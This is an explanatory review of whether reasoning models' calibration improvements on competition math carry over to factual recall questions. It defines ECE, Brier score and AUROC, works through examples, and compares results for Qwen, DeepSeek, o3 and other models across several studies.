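# Whether calibration gains from reasoning on math transfer to factual recall questions

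## Calibration, derivation and recall

A language model can state how confident it is in an answer, for instance "80% sure". It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models are often better calibrated than their predecessors on mathematics and science. It is less clear whether the improvement extends to factual recall questions.

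Two questions show why calibration gains from math might not transfer to factual recall. The first, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. A solver who gets 0.618 for a = 2 can check it by substitution: √2.618 is 1.618, 2 − 1.618 is 0.382, and √0.382 is 0.618 again. An algebra mistake would have shown up as a mismatch. The second is a factual recall question, meaning that the answer has to be remembered. It asks on what date the US recording industry's trade body certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold. The answer, October 23, 2018, can't be derived from the question. A model can give the date if it retained it from its training text, but otherwise it can only guess, however long it reasons.

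Some evidence fits the contrast. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering. The later figure was usually a little better, and the improvement was largest on math, where solving the problem produces information that the question alone lacks. But models can still be worse calibrated on derivations than on facts. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had larger calibration errors on math and logic than on trivia. Any explanation should therefore address how reasoning changes calibration on each kind of question, separately from how well calibrated the model is before reasoning.

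### Kinds of model

Most comparisons involve three kinds of model, and Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested examples of each.

An instruct model is trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Its developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training strengthens the ones that score well, mainly to make its responses fit what users want. Examples include DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba.

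A distilled reasoning model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill-Qwen models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples from its own stronger model, about 600,000 of which were long reasoning traces. A distilled model learns to copy its teacher's expressions of certainty, but it may well have stored fewer facts than the teacher.

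Other reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and let a simple rule check the final answers. Each attempt then received the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and formatting earns them all the same, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the former. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Over the run, accuracy on a hard competition set rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and fuller of second looks, many of them opening with the word "wait". As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a correctness-only reward of this kind pays nothing for a wrong answer and nothing for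 an abstention, so a guess can only help; they and others have tried calibration rewards, which also score the stated confidence.

A study's choice of models affects how well it can isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B are R1-Distill-Qwen models that were trained further with reinforcement learning, on code and math respectively, so comparing them with their starting models comes close to isolating the effect of that last step. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is less controlled, because R1 is not a direct continuation of V3 and its training mixed reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on both reasoning and other data. Alibaba's Qwen3 allows the most controlled comparison, since the same weights can answer with or without long reasoning.

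Developers publish little about calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Stated confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three ways to measure a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the figure it writes when asked (its stated confidence), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These measures can give different results. Most of the studies of reasoning models use stated confidence, partly because it is available for any model, including those whose internals are private.

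*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) formalizes the set-up. Given a question x, the model writes a reasoning trace r, an answer a and a confidence c between 0 and 1, generating c with x, r and a in context. Reasoning could therefore improve the confidence estimate even when it doesn't change the answer. For example, if the trace switches back and forth between two candidate answers, that is a reason for lower confidence.

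Researchers ask models to state their confidence, but they use different prompts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, told models to reason about the question, reason about their own confidence, and then pick one of ten classes running from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Zeng and colleagues tried percentages, probabilities, and a second turn of conversation in which the model assessed the answer it had just given. Figures from different prompts are hard to compare because the prompt itself can change the result. On competition math, the second turn cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B from 76 points to 42, with no change to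 the model.

### Three measures and a worked example

Calibration concerns the level of a model's confidence, while discrimination concerns whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. Three measures together cover both properties.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

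$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties count one half:

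$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win if you drew one right and one wrong answer and bet on the one with the higher confidence. Choosing by coin flip would give 0.5. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

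Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The model's ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.20. For the Brier score, the three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; at 0.7, each right answer contributes 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49; the two wrong answers at 0.3 contribute 0.09 each. These sum to 2.18, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.218. For AUROC, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 7. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78. The model is overconfident by 20 points on average, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

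ECE alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a model gets 5% of the questions on a test right and gives 5% confidence for every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every correct answer has the same confidence as every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence figures don't help a user pick out the few correct answers. Grimbly (2026) makes the same point in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* with a model at 30%. The Brier score only partly avoids this problem. It improves when confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but in the 5% case it is 0.0475, far below the 0.218 of the much more informative model above, because nearly every answer is wrong and the stated confidence is low. Brier scores from tests of very different difficulty are therefore not directly comparable.

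According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a model's ECE tends to shrink as the number of answers grows, and it also depends on the choice of bins. A model can therefore look worse calibrated on a small math test than on a large factual one just because the math test has fewer answers.

### The test sets

The usual math test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are single numbers. The 2024 and 2025 sets have 30 problems each. Zeng and colleagues ran each set five times, which makes the averages more stable, but the two sets contain only 60 different problems. MATH500 is broader and generally easier, with 500 problems from seven subjects at five levels of difficulty.

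The factual questions come from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which cover fairly common knowledge. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected about 95,000 questions that trivia enthusiasts had written for quiz websites. Many contain several clues. For example, one asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City, and the last clue alone is enough to identify Brigham Young. NonambigQA is drawn from questions that people typed into Google. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) notes that more than half of those were underspecified, and NonambigQA keeps only questions with a single reading. Yoon and colleagues chose the two sets because reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them, so a difference in calibration is unlikely to come from more correct answers.

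SimpleQA is a much harder test. Wei and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people write 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. The *Cry Pretty* question comes from this set, and about a third of the answers are dates. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 72% of TriviaQA and 52% of NonambigQA correctly in tests by Yoon and colleagues, but only 5% of SimpleQA in tests by Zeng and colleagues, so the accuracy in the 5% example above is realistic. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found noisy labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicates, and released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

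SimpleQA also has a grade that math tests lack, "not attempted", for responses that neither give the reference answer nor contradict it, such as "I don't know". A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it, and incorrect if it contradicts the answer, even with a hedge.

Many studies, including that of Zeng and colleagues, compute factual calibration only on attempted questions, because an abstention has no answer whose correctness a confidence could predict. Two models can therefore take the same test and have their calibration measured on different questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If it declines 50 and answers the rest at 80% confidence, it gets 40 of 50 right and its ECE is zero. If it also guesses at the other 50 with 80% confidence and gets them all wrong, its ECE is 0.40, even though its knowledge and its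 confidence on the original 50 are unchanged. Several reasoning models decline fewer questions than their instruct counterparts, so this can directly affect comparisons between them.

### Two meanings of transfer

The claim that a calibration gain transfers from math to facts can mean two things. The model's average confidence on factual questions may come to match its accuracy, so that a model that used to state 70% and score 50% now states about 50%. Or the ranking may improve, so that right answers more often get higher confidence than wrong ones. Two variations on the ten answers from the worked example show that either can change without the other. Lowering every confidence by 0.2 changes the average but keeps the ranking. If the wrong answer at 0.9 instead swaps confidences with a right answer at 0.7, the ranking improves and the average stays the same.

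| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 0.20 | 0.218 | 0.78 |
| Every confidence lowered by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.178 | 0.78 |
| One wrong and one right answer swapped | 0.28 | 0.178 | 0.94 |

The Brier score improves by the same amount in both cases, but expected calibration error (ECE) falls in one and rises in the other. Reporting ECE alone would therefore make the better-informed model look like a failure.

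A model's overall level of confidence is easier to fix than its ranking of answers by confidence. With a batch of graded answers, one can rescale the model's confidence to match its accuracy, but rescaling that preserves the ranking cannot change AUROC. When Grimbly recalibrated models on questions in African languages, ECE fell, but the share of questions they could answer without exceeding their English error rate did not change. Similarly, an overconfident model that learned general caution from hard math problems could end up with average confidence that matches its accuracy on factual questions, without getting better at telling which facts it knows. Better ranking on factual questions is therefore stronger evidence that a model has become better at judging what it knows.

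## How much of the calibration gain on math comes from higher accuracy

On competition math, reasoning models have much lower calibration errors than instruct models. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.752 on AIME. Its distilled reasoning version had 0.240, and Skywork-OR1-32B, which had further reinforcement learning on math, had 0.183. But accuracy also rose, from 9.7% for Qwen2.5-32B to 65.7% for the distilled version and 51.3% for Skywork-OR1-32B. An overconfident model that gets more answers right has a lower ECE even if its stated confidence stays the same. For example, a model that always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.80 when it is right 10% of the time and 0.20 when it is right 70% of the time.

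Most of the fall in ECE on math comes from higher accuracy. The ranking of answers by confidence also improved on math, which higher accuracy doesn't explain, but the ranking did not improve on SimpleQA.

### Accuracy plus ECE

Zeng and colleagues told eight models to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. Their tables report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. The two figures still put a ceiling on it. Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the signed gaps in the bins, and that sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute gaps, which is the ECE:

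$$\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

Average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no bin is underconfident. No bin is underconfident in the earlier worked example of ten answers, so accuracy of 0.50 plus ECE of 0.20 equals the average confidence of 0.70. Lowering every confidence by 0.2 makes the top bin slightly underconfident, and the sum of 0.54 then exceeds the average confidence of 0.50.

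For models as overconfident as these, the sum should be close to the real average. If a model is overconfident in every bin, different ways of binning should give the same ECE, because the choice of bins cancels out of the formula. Zeng and colleagues also calculated ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin, and on AIME the two versions never differed by more than 0.006. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) directly measured average overconfidence and ECE for models stating how likely their code was to be secure, and found that the two closely matched.

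| Model | Kind | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | distilled, then RL on code | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.799 | 0.873 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.695 | 0.615 |
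| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.897 | 0.813 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | distilled, then RL on math | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruct | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL and fine-tuning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.705 |

ECE was 51 points lower in the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B than in the original, and accuracy was 56 points higher. Estimated average confidence rose slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.90. The whole gain therefore came from accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which had been far too high.

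By contrast, Skywork's further training lowered estimated confidence by 20 points, to about 0.70. It also lowered accuracy by 14 points, which is odd for extra training on math, so ECE improved by only 6 points despite the large drop in the model's stated confidence.

The other comparisons look more like the first one. DeepCoder's ECE was 12 points lower than that of the distilled model it started from, and higher accuracy accounted for 11 of those points. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 43 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, even though its estimated confidence was slightly higher. Skywork's drop in confidence was also smaller outside math. Its estimated confidence was only about 3 points below the distilled model's on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions mostly in science, and SuperGPQA, a similar set across graduate subjects. R1's estimated confidence was 6 or 7 points below V3's on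 those two sets, so reasoning training can lower confidence even when the test isn't hard math.

When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn instead, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, compared with 0.193 for the distilled model and 0.076 for Skywork. If Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy stayed near 10%, its average confidence was then at most about 0.39. Much of its overconfidence seems to have come from having to state its confidence in the same response as the answer. DeepSeek-V3's ECE fell only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.502.

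### Later measurements on math and science

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, testing Qwen3 with its long reasoning switched on and off. On 2,841 questions in physics, chemistry and computer science, reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 70.9% to 85.6% and halved its ECE, from 0.251 to 0.126. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which went from 0.96 to 0.98, so the model was about as confident as before but right more often.

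Yang and colleagues then tried to compare the two modes at equal accuracy. They reweighted the reasoning mode's answers, counting each right answer 0.83 times and each wrong one 2.02 times, so that its weighted accuracy was also 70.9%. With these weights, its ECE was 0.261, slightly worse than without reasoning. They found many such reversals across models and tests, and concluded that raw ECE overstates the advantage of reasoning.

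That conclusion is right about raw ECE, but the reweighting has its own bias, which tends to penalize the more accurate model. A model that states 85.6% confidence for every answer and is right 85.6% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to 70.9% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.147, because wrong answers count for more while its stated confidence stays the same. The estimate of average confidence doesn't have this problem, and it supports the more modest claim that reasoning left the 8B model's confidence roughly unchanged.

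Experiments that train a model for correct answers alone give similar results. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, such training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on math from 59.3% to 64.2% and lowered its ECE from 0.344 to 0.315, so accuracy plus ECE rose by 2 points. Training had few low-confidence responses to draw on, because the untrained model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses to the training problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the same kind of before-and-after comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on five math sets. Accuracy plus ECE changed by less than 4 points on four of them but fell by 14 on the fifth, a 2024 competition set, so Skywork is not the only model whose confidence dropped substantially after training on math.

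Accuracy does not explain every difference in calibration between models, though. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested four recent models on 910 problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 0.260 | 0.95 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75% | 0.196 | 0.95 | 0.827 |
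| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 0.138 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 0.036 | 0.86 | 0.895 |

From one Gemini generation to the next, the fall in ECE again comes entirely from higher accuracy. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 has about a quarter of Gemini 3.5 Flash's ECE at nearly the same accuracy, because its average confidence is at least 12 points lower. The comparison can't show what in its training or design made it less overconfident.

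*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found a similar calibration gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In its LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. Accuracy was almost the same for both groups, averaging 54.2% for five reasoning models and 52.8% for six chat models. The reasoning models' average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their average confidence was 13 points lower. R1 had an ECE of 0.031 and V3 had 0.124.

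So reasoning can improve stated confidence itself. But LifeEval is an unusually favourable test of this, because a model that recalls roughly how mortality rises with age can calculate the required probability. No similar calculation gives the probability that it has correctly recalled the date of a record certification.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

Closed models provide another check, and the average confidence is public for several of them. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the data company Scale AI, tested four models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions in many subjects. All four are reasoning models, so the comparison is between generations. The study measured calibration error as a root mean square over bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

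| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Most of the calibration gain from o1 to o3 came from lower confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 points, while average confidence fell by 38. But o3's confidence was not clearly lower on the questions it got wrong. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, and o3's actual scores did not do significantly better. They also found no strong relation between confidence and accuracy within o3's results.

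On GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems that all these models nearly always solve, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but averaged only 84% confidence. Its calibration error was 24%, compared with 3% or 4% for the others. Asking it to explain its confidence removed most of its very low ratings and cut the error to 9%, though it still didn't give the explanations. Its confidence was clearly lower on the hard test than on the easy one, so it responded somewhat to difficulty. But o3 mostly seems to have become less confident overall, which improves calibration when most answers are wrong and worsens it when most are right.

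### Ranking on math and code

AUROC, unlike ECE, doesn't improve just because a model gets more answers right. On AIME it rose from 0.695 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.813 for the distilled model and 0.928 for Skywork. The 14B models and the DeepSeek pair improved too. These figures are less precise than they look, because Qwen2.5-32B gave only about 29 right answers in 300 attempts at the 60 problems. But AUROC rose in all three families, and it also rose on GPQA-Diamond.

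Problem difficulty, at least as measured by other models' performance, accounts for only part of how well reasoning models' stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models just give lower confidence to all their answers on hard problems. Across nine benchmarks, they compared right and wrong answers to questions that were equally hard for the other three models, and stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74.

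The derivation is another likely source of the calibration gain. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied the probabilities that models assign to their own words on simple math problems. The probabilities of the final answer were far too high, since an answer can follow almost inevitably from a mistaken derivation. Averages over the whole response had lower calibration errors for every model and dataset tested, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The derivation thus seems to carry information about correctness that the answer alone doesn't.

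Training for correct answers doesn't always improve ranking this much. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B's AUROC on math rose only from 0.719 to 0.732. The large jump from the distilled model to Skywork may therefore be partly due to the particular training run or the small number of AIME problems.

Code is a useful comparison because, like math, it involves derivation. Zeng and colleagues left it out because most of their models struggled to produce a program and a confidence figure together. Zhang and colleagues used 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and graded the answers by running the programs. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 71% to 89% and ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.109, but AUROC fell from 0.694 to 0.587. The newer model's accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1,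 so it probably stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every program. That gives a low ECE when most programs work, but it is of very little help to a user trying to find the ones that don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.055 and an AUROC of 0.789.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same lack of variety in models they trained on code. The models' stated confidence clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong programs, and such ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. The clustering was present before training, and neither a correctness-only reward nor two kinds of calibration reward removed it. So even where a model can reason its way to an answer and tests can check the result, training doesn't reliably teach it to express how sure it is.

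### Factual questions that both models answered

The improvement in ranking disappears on SimpleQA. Qwen2.5-32B, its distilled version and Skywork had AUROCs of 0.615, 0.611 and 0.615. The 14B models stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, and R1 was only 0.01 above V3. Ranking improved somewhat on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that may change over time, where AUROC at 32B rose from 0.732 to 0.769 and then 0.789. However, some FreshQA questions rest on a false premise, which a model might notice by reasoning, so not all of them test only recall.

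Accuracy and ECE can't simply be added on these tests, because Zeng and colleagues' accuracy covers all questions and their ECE only the attempted ones. Fortunately, they also reported results for the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both an instruct model and its reasoning counterparts answered:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.5% | 0.598 | 0.723 |
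| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.5% | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.4% | 0.591 | 0.765 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 0.815 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 0.663 |

At 32B, accuracy on factual questions barely changed, so it did not rise to match the models' high confidence. Distillation raised estimated confidence by 5 points and made ECE worse. Skywork's reinforcement learning then lowered confidence by 4 points, to about the instruct model's level. The same training had lowered confidence by 20 points on AIME, so little, if any, of the reduction on math carried over to factual questions. The comparison may slightly favor the instruct models because it excludes the questions they declined to answer.

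The DeepSeek pair is the exception. R1's ECE was 18 points lower than V3's, with about 7 of those points coming from higher accuracy and 11 from lower confidence. R1 also seemed to adjust its confidence better on questions that V3 had declined than the distilled model did on questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined. R1 got 11.4% of V3's declined questions right, which was 23 points lower than its accuracy on the shared questions, and its estimated confidence was 18 points lower. The distilled model's accuracy was 14 points lower on Qwen2.5-32B's declined questions, but its confidence was only 6 points lower.

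R1's improvement over V3 is the study's best evidence for a calibration gain on factual questions, but it is hard to attribute to reasoning because R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. R1 is also much larger than the Qwen models, so size could matter. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was nearly the same as V3's, so the gain came mainly from lower overall confidence.

Calibration on factual questions remains poor in newer models. *MSQA* (2026), a SimpleQA-style test of knowledge about different cultures, found an ECE of 0.341 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

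Switching reasoning on can make calibration worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.1% to 64.5% but also raised ECE from 0.251 to 0.289, so confidence must have increased by more than accuracy did. Yoon and colleagues also compared Qwen3's two modes on TriviaQA, but found that reasoning improved calibration.

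## Why studies of factual questions disagree

Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning did not improve a 32B model's calibration on factual questions, but Yoon and colleagues, who tested two of the same reasoning models, found that it did. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at almost the same accuracy. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.702, against 0.623 for the instruct model. Differences in the prompts and in the difficulty of the questions explain much of the disagreement about the level of confidence, but the disagreement about how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones is harder to resolve.

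### Better calibration on common facts

Yoon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared six reasoning models with their instruct counterparts, all of about 32B parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA, and the math and non-math parts of two multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure they counted.

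That count needs two qualifications. On the multiple-choice tests it covers only the Brier score and AUROC, and adding the ECE figures from the appendix would produce a fourth exception. Also, the preprint's main tables give identical results for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, to three decimals on all six sets. One set of figures is probably a copying error, and the two models make up 12 of the 36 comparisons. The other four reasoning models, which include ones from the GLM family (by China's Zhipu) and the EXAONE family (by South Korea's LG), had these results on the factual sets:

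| Model | Kind | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | reasoning | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4-32B | instruct | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
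| GLM-Z1-32B | reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | reasoning | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

All four reasoning models had lower ECEs than their counterparts on NonambigQA, even though they were 3 to 7 points less accurate. Higher accuracy, which accounted for most of the fall in ECE on competition math, therefore can't explain the fall here. The reasoning models instead stated lower confidence on these factual questions. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, puts average confidence at about 0.81 for Qwen2.5 and 0.69 for R1-Distill. The same estimate gives drops of 12 points for Skywork, 11 for GLM-Z1 and 7 for EXAONE-Deep.

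The instruct models' confidence barely varied. On TriviaQA, more than 80% of Qwen2.5's answers fell in the two highest confidence classes, which count as 85% and 95%. R1-Distill's answers were spread over more classes, and its accuracy closely matched its confidence when that confidence was above 60%.

All three official exceptions are on multiple-choice tests, and two of them are on math. Yoon and colleagues trace them to the answer options. When an instruct model gets a result that isn't among the options, it picks the nearest one and states 85% confidence instead of 95%, which raises its AUROC. The model doesn't get this clue on factual questions without options.

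### Question difficulty

TriviaQA and SimpleQA differ enormously in difficulty. R1-Distill got 73% of the first right and 7% of the second, and Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Suppose a model never goes below 55%. Its average confidence is then at least 0.55, and since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy,

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \;\ge\; 0.55 - \text{acc}$$

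A model that never states a confidence below 55% can still be perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 72% of the answers right. Out of 100 answers, it could state 60% confidence for 60 and get 36 of them right, then state 90% for the other 40 and also get 36 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero. On a test where it gets only 7% right, its ECE must be at least 0.48 (0.55 − 0.07), however well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

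So a good ECE on TriviaQA is a poor guide to how well calibrated a model will be on questions it mostly can't answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on difficulty in four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used five tests, from grade-school science, where the models were more than 90% accurate, to SimpleQA, where none reached 40%. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tests was −1, as one would expect if its confidence hardly changed from test to test. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so Claude adjusted its confidence more.

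Difficulty explains why ECE is so high on SimpleQA, but not why the reasoning model did worse than the instruct model, since the instruct model also rarely states confidence below 55%. When a model is overconfident throughout, lowering its confidence by one point lowers its ECE by one point. If R1-Distill's stated confidence had been 8 to 13 points lower than Qwen2.5's on SimpleQA, as it was on the two easier sets, its ECE would have been lower there too.

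### The prompt

Yoon and colleagues had models choose one of ten named classes, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. The appendix to the first study includes a run in which the models stated a number directly, which makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Test | Form of confidence | ECE, Qwen2.5-32B | ECE, R1-Distill-32B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-32B | AUROC, R1-Distill-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
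| TriviaQA | ten classes | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | number | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | ten classes | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | number | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| SimpleQA | percentage | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.615 | 0.611 |

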